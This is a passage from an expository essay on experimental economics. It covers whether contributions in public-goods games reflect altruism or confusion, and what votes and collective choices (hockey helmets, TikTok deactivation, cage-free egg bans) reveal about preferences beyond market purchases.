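In 2013 the biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West described an experiment in which some participants did not know they were playing with other people. These participants could put money into a "black box" that would return some amount to them, and they were not told that their contributions benefited anyone else. They gave about as much as players of the ordinary public-goods game. When the experimenters made the benefits to others clearer, players gave less. If people gave mainly out of concern for others, they should have given less to the black box and more when the benefits to others were clearer.

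Many people also held something back when each unit they put in the pot returned more than one unit to them, even though a selfish player and a generous one would both give everything. This is probably because many people who are unsure of a game choose an amount in the middle, not because they disliked themselves and their group. That amount looks generous when giving nothing would earn the player the most, and mean when giving everything would.

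Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, then had people fill in Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's table for games played with computers. The players divided into the same types as before. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half were conditional cooperators, and these players were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. All the players had answered the usual control questions, which check that players understand the instructions.

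A player who contributes more when a computer contributes more cannot be trying to make the computer better off. The experiment therefore undermines the inference that people who give more when others give more care about others' earnings. It doesn't show that players lack this concern, because the same person could repay a human out of fairness and treat a computer the same way out of habit.

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) studied why contributions decline over repeated rounds. Players who are told both what others gave and what they themselves earned could be reacting to either, so the researchers separated the two kinds of information in a repeated game with 616 participants. Disappointed cooperators need to know what others gave, while players learning to earn more need to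 know their own earnings. The researchers concluded that learning mattered more. Most participants showed signs of confusion, and over half described their own motives as selfish.

Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 published games. A person learning from her own earnings should learn faster when each contribution changes them more. If she gets back 0.4 of each unit she gives, she loses 0.6. If she gets back 0.75, she loses only 0.25, which she could easily overlook among the changes caused by other players. Burton-Chellew and West found that this kind of learning best explained why contributions declined faster in some games than in others. But a higher return also makes each contribution benefit others more, so comparing games with different returns can distinguish learning from concern for others only if the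 two hypotheses predict clearly different rates of decline.

### The defence of social preferences

In *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, Colin Camerer (2013) responded to the proposal that people help others by mistake and stop once they have learned. He argued that evidence from different experimental treatments, cultures and brain studies points to deliberate concern for others. This is a good reason not to judge human kindness by public-goods games alone, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular player in one of these games gave because she cared.

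Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which contributions would earn the most for themselves and for the group, and gave others no such advice. The advice had no statistically significant effect on players' contribution tables, or on their contributions and expectations in a repeated game. If players gave mainly because they didn't know the best strategy, the advice should have reduced giving. But players can read advice without absorbing it, so the result is strongest for those who understood it.

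Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, challenged the computer experiments. Their participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. People then gave more to groups of humans than to groups of computers, and the mix of types differed between the two. Wang and colleagues proposed that people who gave to computers were mainly following social norms, and concluded that experimenters can still infer motives from choices.

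Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that the measured level of confusion depended heavily on the question asked. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to earn the most for herself if the others had given 30 units. Only 2.5 per cent of participants in their first study and 4 per cent in their second misunderstood the game by this measure. But the second study also included Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question, which asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others give. The correct answer is that it doesn't, and 74 per cent of participants got this wrong.

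Strømland and colleagues thought that someone who understands the game should get both questions right. A player might know that the game has only one round but imagine that others will see her contribution before making theirs. Some wrong answers may not reflect real confusion, since a player's earnings do depend on what the others give, even though her best contribution does not. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 74 per cent. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment by Toke Fosgaard and others with 2,042 participants, in which about 40 per cent failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues' after passing a quiz. Confusion there substantially affected which type a player seemed to be.

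Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had credited their ten quiz questions with reducing confusion without running the game with fewer questions for comparison. They also noted that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. Measured confusion also changes with the wording. In Fosgaard's experiment, it differed depending on whether players gave to a pot or took from it. Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler found that people gave more to computers when the instructions called contributions "investments" instead of "donations", perhaps because players reasonably expected an investment to make a profit.

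Wang, Li and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. They took a similar position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. This is good advice for designing an experiment, but it doesn't change how an observer should interpret contributions from confused participants.

The two sides disagree less about the data than the papers' titles suggest. People gave more to humans than to computers, which is hard to explain if the same misunderstanding affected both games equally. They also gave a good deal to computers, which concern for other players' earnings cannot explain. The remaining dispute is over how large the contributions to computers were and whether to call them norm-following or confusion. The choice of label matters little for calculating a player's altruistic weight. If she would have given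 6 units to a computer and gives 10 to her group, at most 4 of those 10 units reflect concern for the people in it.

### A mistaken belief that looks like kindness

A selfish player may cooperate just because she thinks others will react to her choice within the same round. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) model a player who believes others may detect her intentions. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Row loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if Column cooperates. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and thinks Column will do so with probability *p*. She also believes that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability *q* and defect as well.

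If mutual defection is worth 0, she expects 2*p* − 1 from cooperating and 2*p*(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when *pq* is above one half. If both probabilities are 80 per cent, she expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.32 from defecting, so she cooperates even if she gives no weight to Column's payoff. Capraro and Halpern argue that people learn such beliefs in everyday life, where a guilty face can reveal their intentions, and apply them in anonymous games played over computers, where nobody can see their faces.

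The model fits several patterns that altruism also fits. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which people gave more to a public good when each unit returned more and when the group was larger. An altruist would give more in these cases because her gift does more good. A player who thinks that others can detect her intention to hold back would give more because she has more to lose if they stop giving in response.

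The tendency to give more when the return is higher may not hold when people decide only once. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that a higher return did not lead to larger contributions, either in a simple game or in more complex ones with separate groups of providers and donors. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said that they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results. People may overestimate their understanding, as the 74 per cent who failed Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question suggest. But if participants in the one-time games did understand, they were not weighing their own loss against the good their gift would do, and a formula based on that trade-off would mismeasure how much they cared.

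### Fitting a model to one person's choices

An observer can estimate several of a person's motives at once by watching them choose many times with different amounts at stake. Goeree, Holt and Laury did this with ten versions of a public-goods game. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis used many more choices and a simpler kind of game in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, and concluded that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself".

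Stanley and colleagues had participants play binary dictator games, in which one person chooses between two ways of allocating points to herself and a passive partner. Suppose she chooses 3 points each over 4 for herself and 1 for her partner. She might value her partner's points or dislike being ahead. If she then chooses between 3 points each and 3 for herself with 5 for her partner, an altruist would take the second option, while someone who dislikes all inequality would take the first. The researchers drew each of the four payoffs in a game at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games and many such comparisons.

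In the main experiment, 73 students alternated between making their own choices and predicting what others would choose. Each gave about 120 responses, with eight seconds for each. The researchers compared 526 formulas for how people might value the outcomes. The best one had seven parameters: the weight on a person's own payoff, the weight on the partner's payoff, the person's dislike of being behind, the person's dislike of being ahead, and three exponents that let large differences count for more or less than in proportion to their size.

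Stanley and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose motives they had set in advance. Each simulated person made 60 choices, and the researchers compared the motives estimated from those choices with the true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true values.

| Motive in the seven-part formula | Correlation with the true value |
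|---|---|
| Weight on the partner's payoff | 0.86 |
| Weight on one's own payoff | 0.83 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.71 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.60 |
| Exponent on the partner's payoff | 0.67 |
| Exponent on one's own payoff | 0.39 |
| Exponent on inequality | 0.37 |

The two basic weights are good enough to distinguish generous people from selfish ones. The weaker results would be a poor basis for judging an individual, though group averages can still be useful. The simulated people also chose according to the same formula the researchers used to estimate their motives, but nobody knows what formula, if any, real people follow.

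Two accounts of a person's motives can predict her choices almost equally well, as the students' choices show. When the researchers allowed two formulas instead of one, a different formula, which treats payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3 points, fitted 37 of the 73 students better. Yet using the single best formula for everyone achieved 95.4 per cent of the improvement over guessing that was possible with each student's own best formula.

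Stanley and colleagues report that people valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This is the average ratio for 30 students, after the researchers excluded those who gave a negative weight to either person's payoff. A few people with almost no concern for their partner can greatly raise such an average. The same 30 students put an average of 75.5 per cent of their combined weight on themselves, a ratio of about three to one. Treated as altruistic weights, these ratios would be about 0.11 and 0.32, both too low to make someone contribute in the four-player game. The comparison is rough because it ignores inequality and the exponents.

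A third of the students gave their partner's payoff a negative weight, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite. They acknowledge that some of this may be strategic, because players knew how likely they were to meet the same partner again. Participants also received course credit instead of pay, so taking points from someone may have felt more like winning a game than doing harm. Students who predicted others' choices overestimated their concern for partners, putting the average weight on a partner's payoff at about 0.15, compared with the 0.05 estimated from the choices.

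The experiment supports a narrower claim than the quotation suggests. In a dictator game, the chooser decides both payoffs, so she doesn't need to predict what her partner will do. Stanley and colleagues deliberately left out reciprocity, reputation, self-image, norms and strategic thinking, which are among the main explanations for giving in a public-goods game. They propose adding such motives to later models. Such a model would have to estimate what each player expected and how she thought others would react, and several combinations of beliefs and motives might fit the same contribution.

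It would also need varied choices. In Stanley and colleagues' method, a choice between two identical allocations provides no information, and repeating the same choice provides little if the person always answers the same way. An experimenter can vary the payoffs 60 times in an afternoon, but someone who drives to work faces nearly the same traffic and bus timetable every morning.

### Outside the laboratory

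Laboratory players usually have only a few dollars at stake. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. Contestants cooperated less when the jackpot was larger, both in absolute terms and relative to what they might have expected, and older contestants cooperated more. Someone who shares $5 in an experiment may therefore not share $50,000. The show differs slightly from a standard prisoner's dilemma because two contestants who both steal get nothing. A contestant who is sure that the other will steal loses nothing by splitting, so cooperating can be less of a sacrifice than it looks.

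Conditional cooperation also appears outside the laboratory, but its effects can be small. In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier used a real appeal to students at the University of Zurich, who could give to two charitable funds each semester. Some students read that 64 per cent of others had given in the past, and some read 46 per cent. Both figures were accurate, but they covered different periods. Students shown the higher figure were slightly more likely to give. They may have wanted to do their fair share or taken the figure as a sign that the funds were worthwhile.

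A stronger test compares the same people's choices in a game and in real life. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt did this in 2011 with Brazilian fishermen and shrimpers who shared a lake. Those who gave more in a public-goods game used nets and traps with larger holes, which let young fish and shrimp escape. Their choices in the game were therefore linked to their behaviour in a real commons, though both may reflect a habit of following local rules more than concern for their neighbours' income.

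Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez found much weaker links in 2019. People's choices in several games, including a public-goods game, explained little of how they responded to requests for help or donations, or of what they said they had done in the past. The fishermen played a game that closely resembled their work, whereas lending a stranger a phone or giving to charity involves different sacrifices and norms than a public-goods game does. A person's contribution in such a game may predict how she treats a shared fishery much better than it predicts whether she will help someone carry boxes.

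## What the same people choose when a choice would bind everyone

A player controls only her own move, so she can't choose between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. A researcher can let her decide between them through a binding collective choice, which is a vote, rule or offer that fixes everyone's move at once, and then compare her answer with what she does when she acts alone.

### Hockey helmets

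In 1969, *Newsweek* asked why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets, shortly after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick. The economist Thomas Schelling quoted some of the answers in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). One player thought it was "foolish not to wear a helmet" but didn't wear one because the others didn't. He said "nobody would mind" if the league made them all wear one. Don Awrey was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would wear a helmet from then on, but according to Schelling he kept playing without one.

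A columnist in the Taipei Times (2005) attributed the players' behaviour to competition. A bareheaded player sees and hears a little better, which helps his team, but he is more likely to get hurt. Suppose he values the advantage at 3 and avoiding the extra danger at 2. He gains 1 by taking his helmet off, whatever the others do. If everyone does the same, the advantages cancel out but the danger remains, so each player is 2 worse off than if they had all kept their helmets on. The columnist saw the same pattern in families who bid for houses near good schools. They push up prices, and half of all children still go to schools in the bottom half.

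*Newsweek* also mentioned vanity and the fear of ridicule. If a helmet is embarrassing only when few people wear one, the players are in an assurance game, and one season of compulsory helmets might change the habit for good. Players who want the competitive advantage, however, would take their helmets off again as soon as the league dropped the rule. Both kinds of player would vote for the rule, so the vote would show that they prefer a league where everyone wears a helmet, but not why they currently play without one.

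According to the columnist, hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but he cited no specific vote. The only evidence at the start of Schelling's article is one player's remark to a magazine. The example illustrates the test well but is weak evidence of what hockey players wanted.

Schelling also warned that a rule can change the outcomes people are choosing between. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Schelling gave the example of boys who would never hire a dinner jacket for a school dance but liked being forced to wear one. A vote for compulsory helmets therefore shows that a player prefers a league where everyone must wear one to a league where few do. He might feel differently about a league where everyone chose to wear one.

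A binding choice can cover only part of the group. Schelling used *k* for the smallest number of people who would all gain by cooperating even if nobody else did. In the four-player public-goods game, *k* is three, because three players who give everything end up with more than if nobody gave, but two players who do so don't. An experimenter could offer three players a contract that leaves out the fourth. Anyone who signed would show that she prefers three contributors to none, even though the fourth player would end up with 44.

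### Shopping at Wal-Mart

The writer Tom Slee made a similar argument about everyday purchases in *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart*. He was arguing against the belief that the free market guarantees people get what they want as long as they can make individual choices. He called this belief "MarketThink" in *Voting With Their Feet?* (2005), shortly before the book came out.

In the example behind the book's title, as the blog aaronsw retells it, a Wal-Mart opens outside a town whose residents enjoy its busy centre of independent shops. Suppose each resident would save $300 a year at Wal-Mart and thinks a lively centre is worth $500 a year. Her own spending hardly affects whether the centre survives, so she shops at Wal-Mart. When everyone does this, the shops close, and each resident has saved $300 but lost something worth $500 to her.

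If the centre were worth only $100 to each resident, they would still shop at Wal-Mart and be happy with the result. We couldn't tell the two towns apart by where people shop, but we could by holding a vote on whether to let the store open, if the residents understood what would happen to the centre.

Other examples in the book involve different obstacles. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, recounts Slee's version of a problem with used cars. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a sound car and $10,000 for one with hidden faults, and the owners would accept those prices, but she can't tell the cars apart. If she offers $12,000 as a compromise, only the owners of faulty cars will sell to her, so she ends up paying $10,000 for a kind of car she didn't want. Her purchase reflects what she could safely buy. A law requiring honest inspections might let her buy a sound car,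 and her support for that law would be better evidence of her preference than the car she bought.

The economist Alex Tabarrok praised the book as a primer on such problems, and Slee (2007) quotes his review with pleasure in *A response to Alex Tabarrok*. Tabarrok also complained, in Marginal Revolution's *No one makes you shop at Wal-Mart* (2007), that Slee opens by denouncing inequality without connecting it to his argument. He wrote that there would be plenty of inequality even if people had no trouble coordinating. This is a fair warning against treating every outcome that someone dislikes as a trap.

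### Leaving TikTok alone or with everyone else

A student may open TikTok every day but wish that nobody on her campus used it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which many participants resembled her. The researchers asked each participant for two prices, one for quitting a platform on their own and one for having everyone quit.

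Bursztyn and colleagues recruited undergraduates through College Pulse, a company that runs online surveys of American students. In July 2023, 1,713 people began the TikTok survey. Two thirds had used the app in the past month, and 57 per cent of these users agreed to join a study that might require them to deactivate their accounts. After excluding people who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with the price their own answers implied, the researchers had 371 users and 336 non-users. A second survey that August and September included 235 Instagram users, 25 people who did not use Instagram and, for comparison, 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps.

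For the first price, each user chose between keeping her account and being paid to deactivate it for four weeks, while nobody else at her university deactivated. The next offer was lower if she accepted and higher if she refused, until the researchers knew her price to within $20. They told her that they would pick one student from her university and have a computer draw an offer. If she was picked and the offer was above her price, she would receive the full offer and have to deactivate.

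This procedure rewards honesty. If a student who would leave for $50 claimed to need $100, she could miss an $80 offer that she would have liked to take. If she claimed to need only $20, she might have to leave for $30. To stop people from taking the money and using the app anyway, the researchers planned to check their profiles and ask for screenshots of their phone use.

To measure the collective price, the researchers asked students to consider a mass deactivation, which would be possible only if they recruited two thirds of the students at the university. One participant, picked at random, would decide anonymously whether all participants deactivated their accounts for four weeks or all kept them. Each student first chose between these options without payment. The researchers then offered her money to switch to the other option for everyone, to find out how much she would turn down.

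A student who chose the deactivation might be tempted to return to TikTok while everyone else was off it. To prevent this, the researchers said that if she went back early, they would end the deactivation for everyone and she would get nothing. They also promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for losing the app. Selfish and generous students therefore had reason to give the same answer, so the collective price does not measure how much weight students gave to others' welfare.

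The next table gives average prices among users, from the published appendix by Bursztyn and colleagues. A negative price means the average user would pay to have everyone leave. In the second row, the researchers had offered to pay the other participants to leave too, but each could still refuse.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
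| Payment required when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Payment required for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Users who chose the mass deactivation when neither option paid | 60% | 46% | 26% |

In the third row, the average benefit of a campus with TikTok is minus $24, though an economist who saw only the first row would conclude that TikTok benefits its average user by $55 every four weeks. For Instagram, the average is only slightly negative, and the median user wanted about $10 to accept a mass deactivation.

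### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

The three TikTok prices give the average user's payoffs relative to a campus where nobody uses TikTok. A campus where everyone uses it is worth −$24 to her. Being the only one without it is worth $55 less than that, or −$79, and being one of the few who still use it is worth $39.

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| **She uses TikTok** | −$24 | $39 |
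| **She has left** | −$79 | $0 |

She does better by using TikTok in either column, but she would rather nobody used it than everybody did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The right-hand column is approximate because the researchers told students to expect about 90 per cent of the others to comply. Individual students may also differ greatly from the averages.

Some students seem to be in an assurance game instead. About 8 per cent of TikTok users would leave alone without payment, and about 28 per cent would leave without payment if the others had also been asked to leave. The additional 20 per cent stay mainly because other people do. The remaining 72 per cent would want payment even then. If the whole campus agreed to quit, most students would have a reason to go back to the app, so the agreement would probably fail without enforcement.

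A student may also regret using TikTok for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users to rank three possibilities, 33 per cent of TikTok users put "only I deactivate" first, though any of them could have deactivated immediately for free. They may have found the app hard to resist, or they may have answered a hypothetical question differently from how they would make a real choice. Another 40 per cent put "everyone deactivates" first, which fits the description of a trap better.

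### How many would rather the platform did not exist?

Students who want a four-week mass deactivation of TikTok on their own campus may still be glad that the app exists. When Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed students, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform they used. The TikTok figure is much lower than the 60 per cent who chose the mass deactivation. Even the TikTok users who preferred a world with the app would have given up an average of $15 for the mass deactivation.

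Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their experiment understates how much students dislike these platforms, because some people would stay on them even during a mass deactivation. Instagram users estimated that 60 per cent of their mutual friends were fellow students, so many of their friends would not take part. The argument fits the Instagram answers, where more people wanted a world without the platform than a campus without it. It fits the TikTok answers poorly, perhaps because some students wanted a break from TikTok during the summer but did not want to lose it forever.

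With either question, a substantial group of people use a product but would rather it did not exist. The size of that group depends on the question.

### Measuring the fear of missing out

The researchers asked people to explain, in their own words, why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist. They sorted the answers by hand into five categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

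| Reason given | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 40% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 21% |
| Addiction | 33% | 11% |
| Productivity or convenience | 6% | 8% |

The fifth category was information. The language model GPT-4 sorted the same answers and produced similar totals, so other readers would probably have applied the categories similarly.

The categories are open to dispute. The researchers counted anyone who wrote about feeling out of the loop, wanting to stay connected or using the app because others did under "fear of missing out". But someone who uses Instagram to keep up with a friend abroad may be enjoying a benefit rather than avoiding the penalty of being left out. Either motive would make her want to stay, but only avoiding a penalty would make her wish the platform didn't exist.

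In answer to a second question, users described how they would feel if they alone deactivated. Among Instagram users who preferred a world without the platform, 38 per cent wrote about missing out, 35 per cent expected not to mind, and 18 per cent saw a benefit. Among those who preferred a world with Instagram, 41 per cent wrote about missing out, so people who fear being left out are no more likely than others to prefer a world without it. The fear helps explain why students stay, but the prices are better evidence that many of them are trapped.

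### What the map apps suggest

Bursztyn and colleagues included map apps to check whether their questions would make any product look like a trap. A map app is useful even if nobody else has one, and a student without one doesn't miss jokes or invitations. The average user wanted to be paid $17 to accept everyone losing their map apps, so the questions did not automatically produce a negative price.

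Yet the collective price for map apps was $32 lower than the individual price, and 26 per cent of users chose mass deactivation for no payment, though only about one in twenty said they would prefer a world without these apps. Some who chose deactivation may dislike technology companies or other people's constant phone use, as the researchers suggest. Others may have misunderstood the collective question or answered it carelessly.

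If all of the $32 came from the way the questions were asked, and the same error affected the social media prices, the corrected collective prices would be about $8 for TikTok instead of −$24, and about $26 for Instagram instead of −$6. Neither platform would then make its average user worse off. This correction is probably too large, because some of the students' objections to other people's phones may be genuine. Still, the negative averages are less certain than the gap between the two prices. Instagram's gap was $21 larger than that of the map apps, a difference unlikely to arise by chance, and TikTok's was $47 larger.

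The difference in price scales is a smaller concern. Students could state a negative price only for the collective choice, because nobody needs to pay to delete their own account. To see how much this mattered, the researchers assumed that every user willing to delete their own account for nothing would have paid $210 to do so. The average individual price was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

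### Who took part and what they believed

Only 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may like social media more than those who agreed. Of those who agreed, 57 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent of all the users asked, which is still a large share. The average prices are harder to defend, because the researchers have no prices for people who refused.

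Some of those people may also be trapped. Among Instagram users who declined, 41 per cent said they didn't want to be without their accounts while their friends were still on the platform. The final sample was also 68 per cent female and consisted entirely of American college students, so the figures may not apply to, for example, a retired woman who uses Instagram to look at pictures of her grandchildren.

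The collective choice also depended on a promise that the researchers were unlikely to keep, because only about 7 per cent of undergraduates at the participants' colleges belonged to College Pulse, far short of the two thirds required. No university reached the threshold, so no mass deactivation took place. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their instructions came close to deceiving participants, but saw no other practical way to give the choice real consequences.

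In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it relatively likely would have paid $19 for it, while those who thought it unlikely wanted $4 to accept it. If students had chosen the deactivation only because they thought it would never happen, those who thought it unlikely should have favoured it more. The comparison is not conclusive, because people who want something may persuade themselves that it is likely.

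Students could also be wrong about what would happen if they left the app on their own. A student who believes her friends will forget her may find that they text her instead. Her high individual price would then reflect a mistaken belief, and she might escape the trap by trying a month without the app. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that some fears of exclusion may be exaggerated. But a false belief can keep a student on a platform as effectively as a true one, and in both cases her daily use does not show that she likes a campus full of users.

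### Buying one kind of egg and voting for another

A much larger comparison comes from California. According to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop*, 63 per cent of voters there chose in 2008 to ban small cages for laying hens, when 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in such cages. Economists call this difference the vote-buy gap. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite a study of supermarkets across the country in which cage-free white eggs cost about $1 more per dozen, a premium of 56 per cent. The gap has persisted, though it is smaller. NC State (2022) compared a vote to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens with retail data in which cage-free eggs made up 14 per cent of Californian consumption.

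Most people who voted for the 2008 ban probably also bought eggs from caged hens. Some voters, such as vegans, buy no eggs, but WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs* reports that 94 per cent of American households buy them. Even if every non-buyer and every buyer of cage-free eggs had voted for the ban, they would account for only about 16 of the 63 percentage points in favour. This rough estimate assumes that voters are like shoppers.

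Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* by observing the same people buying and voting. According to Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, participants first used real money to choose among a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with ordinary eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted in groups of about five or fifty on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

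About 80 per cent of those who had picked the cheaper cookie in the basic version voted to ban it. Some might not have realised that it contained eggs from caged hens, so the researchers gave one group clearer information. The gap between votes and purchases shrank a little, but the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks that contained cage-free eggs.

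A collective-action trap could explain this. Suppose a shopper would pay 10 cents to improve conditions for the hens that lay a dozen eggs, but cage-free eggs cost $1 more, so she buys ordinary ones. In a group of five who each buy a dozen, a ban on ordinary eggs would cost her $1 and bring improvements she values at 50 cents, so she votes against it. In a group of fifty, she values the improvements at $5 and votes for the ban. Her preferences are the same in both votes, but the ban helps more hens in the larger group and still costs her $1.

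If this were the main reason for the gap, the gap should be wider in larger groups. Lusk and his colleagues found the opposite. Paul reports in *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, the thesis behind the article, that none of the explanations they tested, including this one, received strong support. The researchers were left with the possibility that people apply different standards when they vote and when they shop. The same person may consider how hens should live when she votes and what she wants to eat when she shops. If so, her vote is better evidence than her shopping of what she would defend as right, but no single ranking fits both choices.

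In the second round of shopping, between 22 and 43 per cent of the voters who had bought a cookie before the ban bought none, depending on the version of the experiment. People in a trap should welcome a rule that frees them from it. Some of these voters may have thought better treatment of hens was worth losing a cookie, but others may not have considered what they would do once the cheap cookie was gone.

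### Are votes too cheap to trust?

The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that a vote is poor evidence of what a voter wants to happen. A shopper who picks cage-free eggs pays an extra dollar a dozen every time, but a vote to ban caged eggs costs the voter money only if it decides the result. If she eats 25 dozen eggs a year, the ban would cost her about $25 annually. With a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, her vote has an expected cost of less than a thousandth of a cent a year. She can enjoy supporting animal welfare at almost no cost, much as a fan enjoys cheering for a team.

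The cookie experiment is a useful test because one vote is much more likely to decide the outcome in a small group. Suppose a majority decides and each of the other voters has an 80 per cent chance of supporting the ban. One person's vote would be decisive about 15 per cent of the time in a group of five, but only a few times in a million in a group of fifty. If people voted for the ban mainly to express an attitude, more of them should have done so in the large groups, where their votes were less likely to limit what they could buy. Instead, the gap between votes and purchases was larger in the small groups. This is good evidence that people sometimes vote against their own purchases even when their votes matter. But only a snack was at stake, and a household facing higher egg prices every week might be less willing to vote for a ban.

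The objection is harder to dismiss for TikTok. Suppose two thirds of the students at a university of 10,000 participate, and one of them thinks the mass deactivation has a 45 per cent chance of going ahead. The researchers planned to choose at random between two versions of it, and she has only a small chance of being the one to decide, so her answer has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of taking effect. Turning down $20 to have everyone leave would cost her less than a tenth of a cent on average. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the choice was unlikely to count, but reply that the size of the stakes often makes little difference in experiments.

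Comparing the researchers' questions gives better evidence. The individual choice was also unlikely to take effect, because the researchers would pick only one student from each university. Students could have expressed contempt for TikTok by offering to leave it for nothing, yet 92 per cent of users asked for money. The low chance of a choice taking effect doesn't by itself explain why people wanted payment to leave by themselves but would give up money for everyone to leave. Students may still have found it more satisfying to condemn a platform when they could imagine closing it for the whole campus.

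The objection is weakest for the hypothetical questions, because nobody could mistake them for real decisions. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44 per cent of people who owned luxury-brand goods would prefer a world without those brands, and 91 per cent of iPhone owners wanted a new model released every two years instead of every year.

These answers are stated attitudes, so they deserve less weight than the prices. An iPhone owner who wants fewer new models can already keep her phone for two years. If she would do so only when everyone else did, she may be in a trap like the student's, or she may just be worried about waste. A better test would offer to delay everyone's upgrade, including hers, at a price she would actually have to pay.

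## Reading values from prices in public policy

Governments often have to put a money value on things nobody sells, such as a cleaner river or a lower risk of death at work. They usually estimate it from what people pay or accept in a related market. In a collective-action trap, this estimate can be misleading, because market prices depend on what each person would give up if nobody else changed their behavior, while a policy changes what everyone does.

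### Public goods and false signals

In 1938, Samuelson proposed a method for inferring preferences from purchases. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), he explained why purchases don't reveal preferences for what he called collective consumption goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes his conclusion that no decentralised system of prices can determine how much of these goods a society should have. Each person gains by pretending "to have less interest in a given collective consumption activity than he really has".

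Suppose a street lamp costs $2,000 and is worth $5 to each of 1,000 households. Together they value it at $5,000, but no household would buy one, so an official who went by sales would conclude that nobody wants street lamps. Asking households how much they value the lamp doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the council taxes each household by the amount it names, a household that says "nothing" saves $5 and almost certainly gets the lamp anyway. If the council promises that the answers won't affect anyone's tax, a household that wants the lamp can safely claim it is worth $500.

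In the 1970s economists designed taxes to encourage people to report honestly how much they value a shared good. Suppose three neighbours would split the $300 price of a lamp equally. Ann values it at $180, Bob at $60 and Carla at $70, so after paying $100 each, Ann gains $80, Bob loses $40 and Carla loses $30. They build the lamp because the group gains $10 overall. Without Ann's report they would not have built it, so she also pays a tax equal to the $70 that the others lose, which leaves her $10 ahead. If the lamp were worth only $150 to her, exaggerating to get it built would leave her $20 worse off. Ann therefore has no reason to overstate or understate its value to her, though the scheme can fail if neighbours agree on false reports in advance.

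A government can learn less from purchases than it might hope, even for ordinary goods. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, ask what a planner can conclude from a list of people's past purchases if she assumes that they prefer more to less and like mixtures at least as well as extremes. She can sometimes show that a proposal would be wasteful whatever people's exact tastes, but the ranking she can infer usually leaves many alternatives uncompared. She has no purchases to study for the street lamp.

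### The saving problem

A government that builds a sea wall takes resources from people alive now to benefit people not yet born. To compare the two, economists reduce future benefits by a percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate. The choice of rate can decide whether the wall is judged worth building. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $7,600 today at a rate of 5 per cent, and about $370,000 at 1 per cent.

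Many economists base the discount rate on what people earn on their savings. They reason that someone who refuses to save at a given return must discount the future at a higher rate than that return. Sen (1961) and Stephen Marglin (1963) argued that the refusal may instead come from a collective-action trap.

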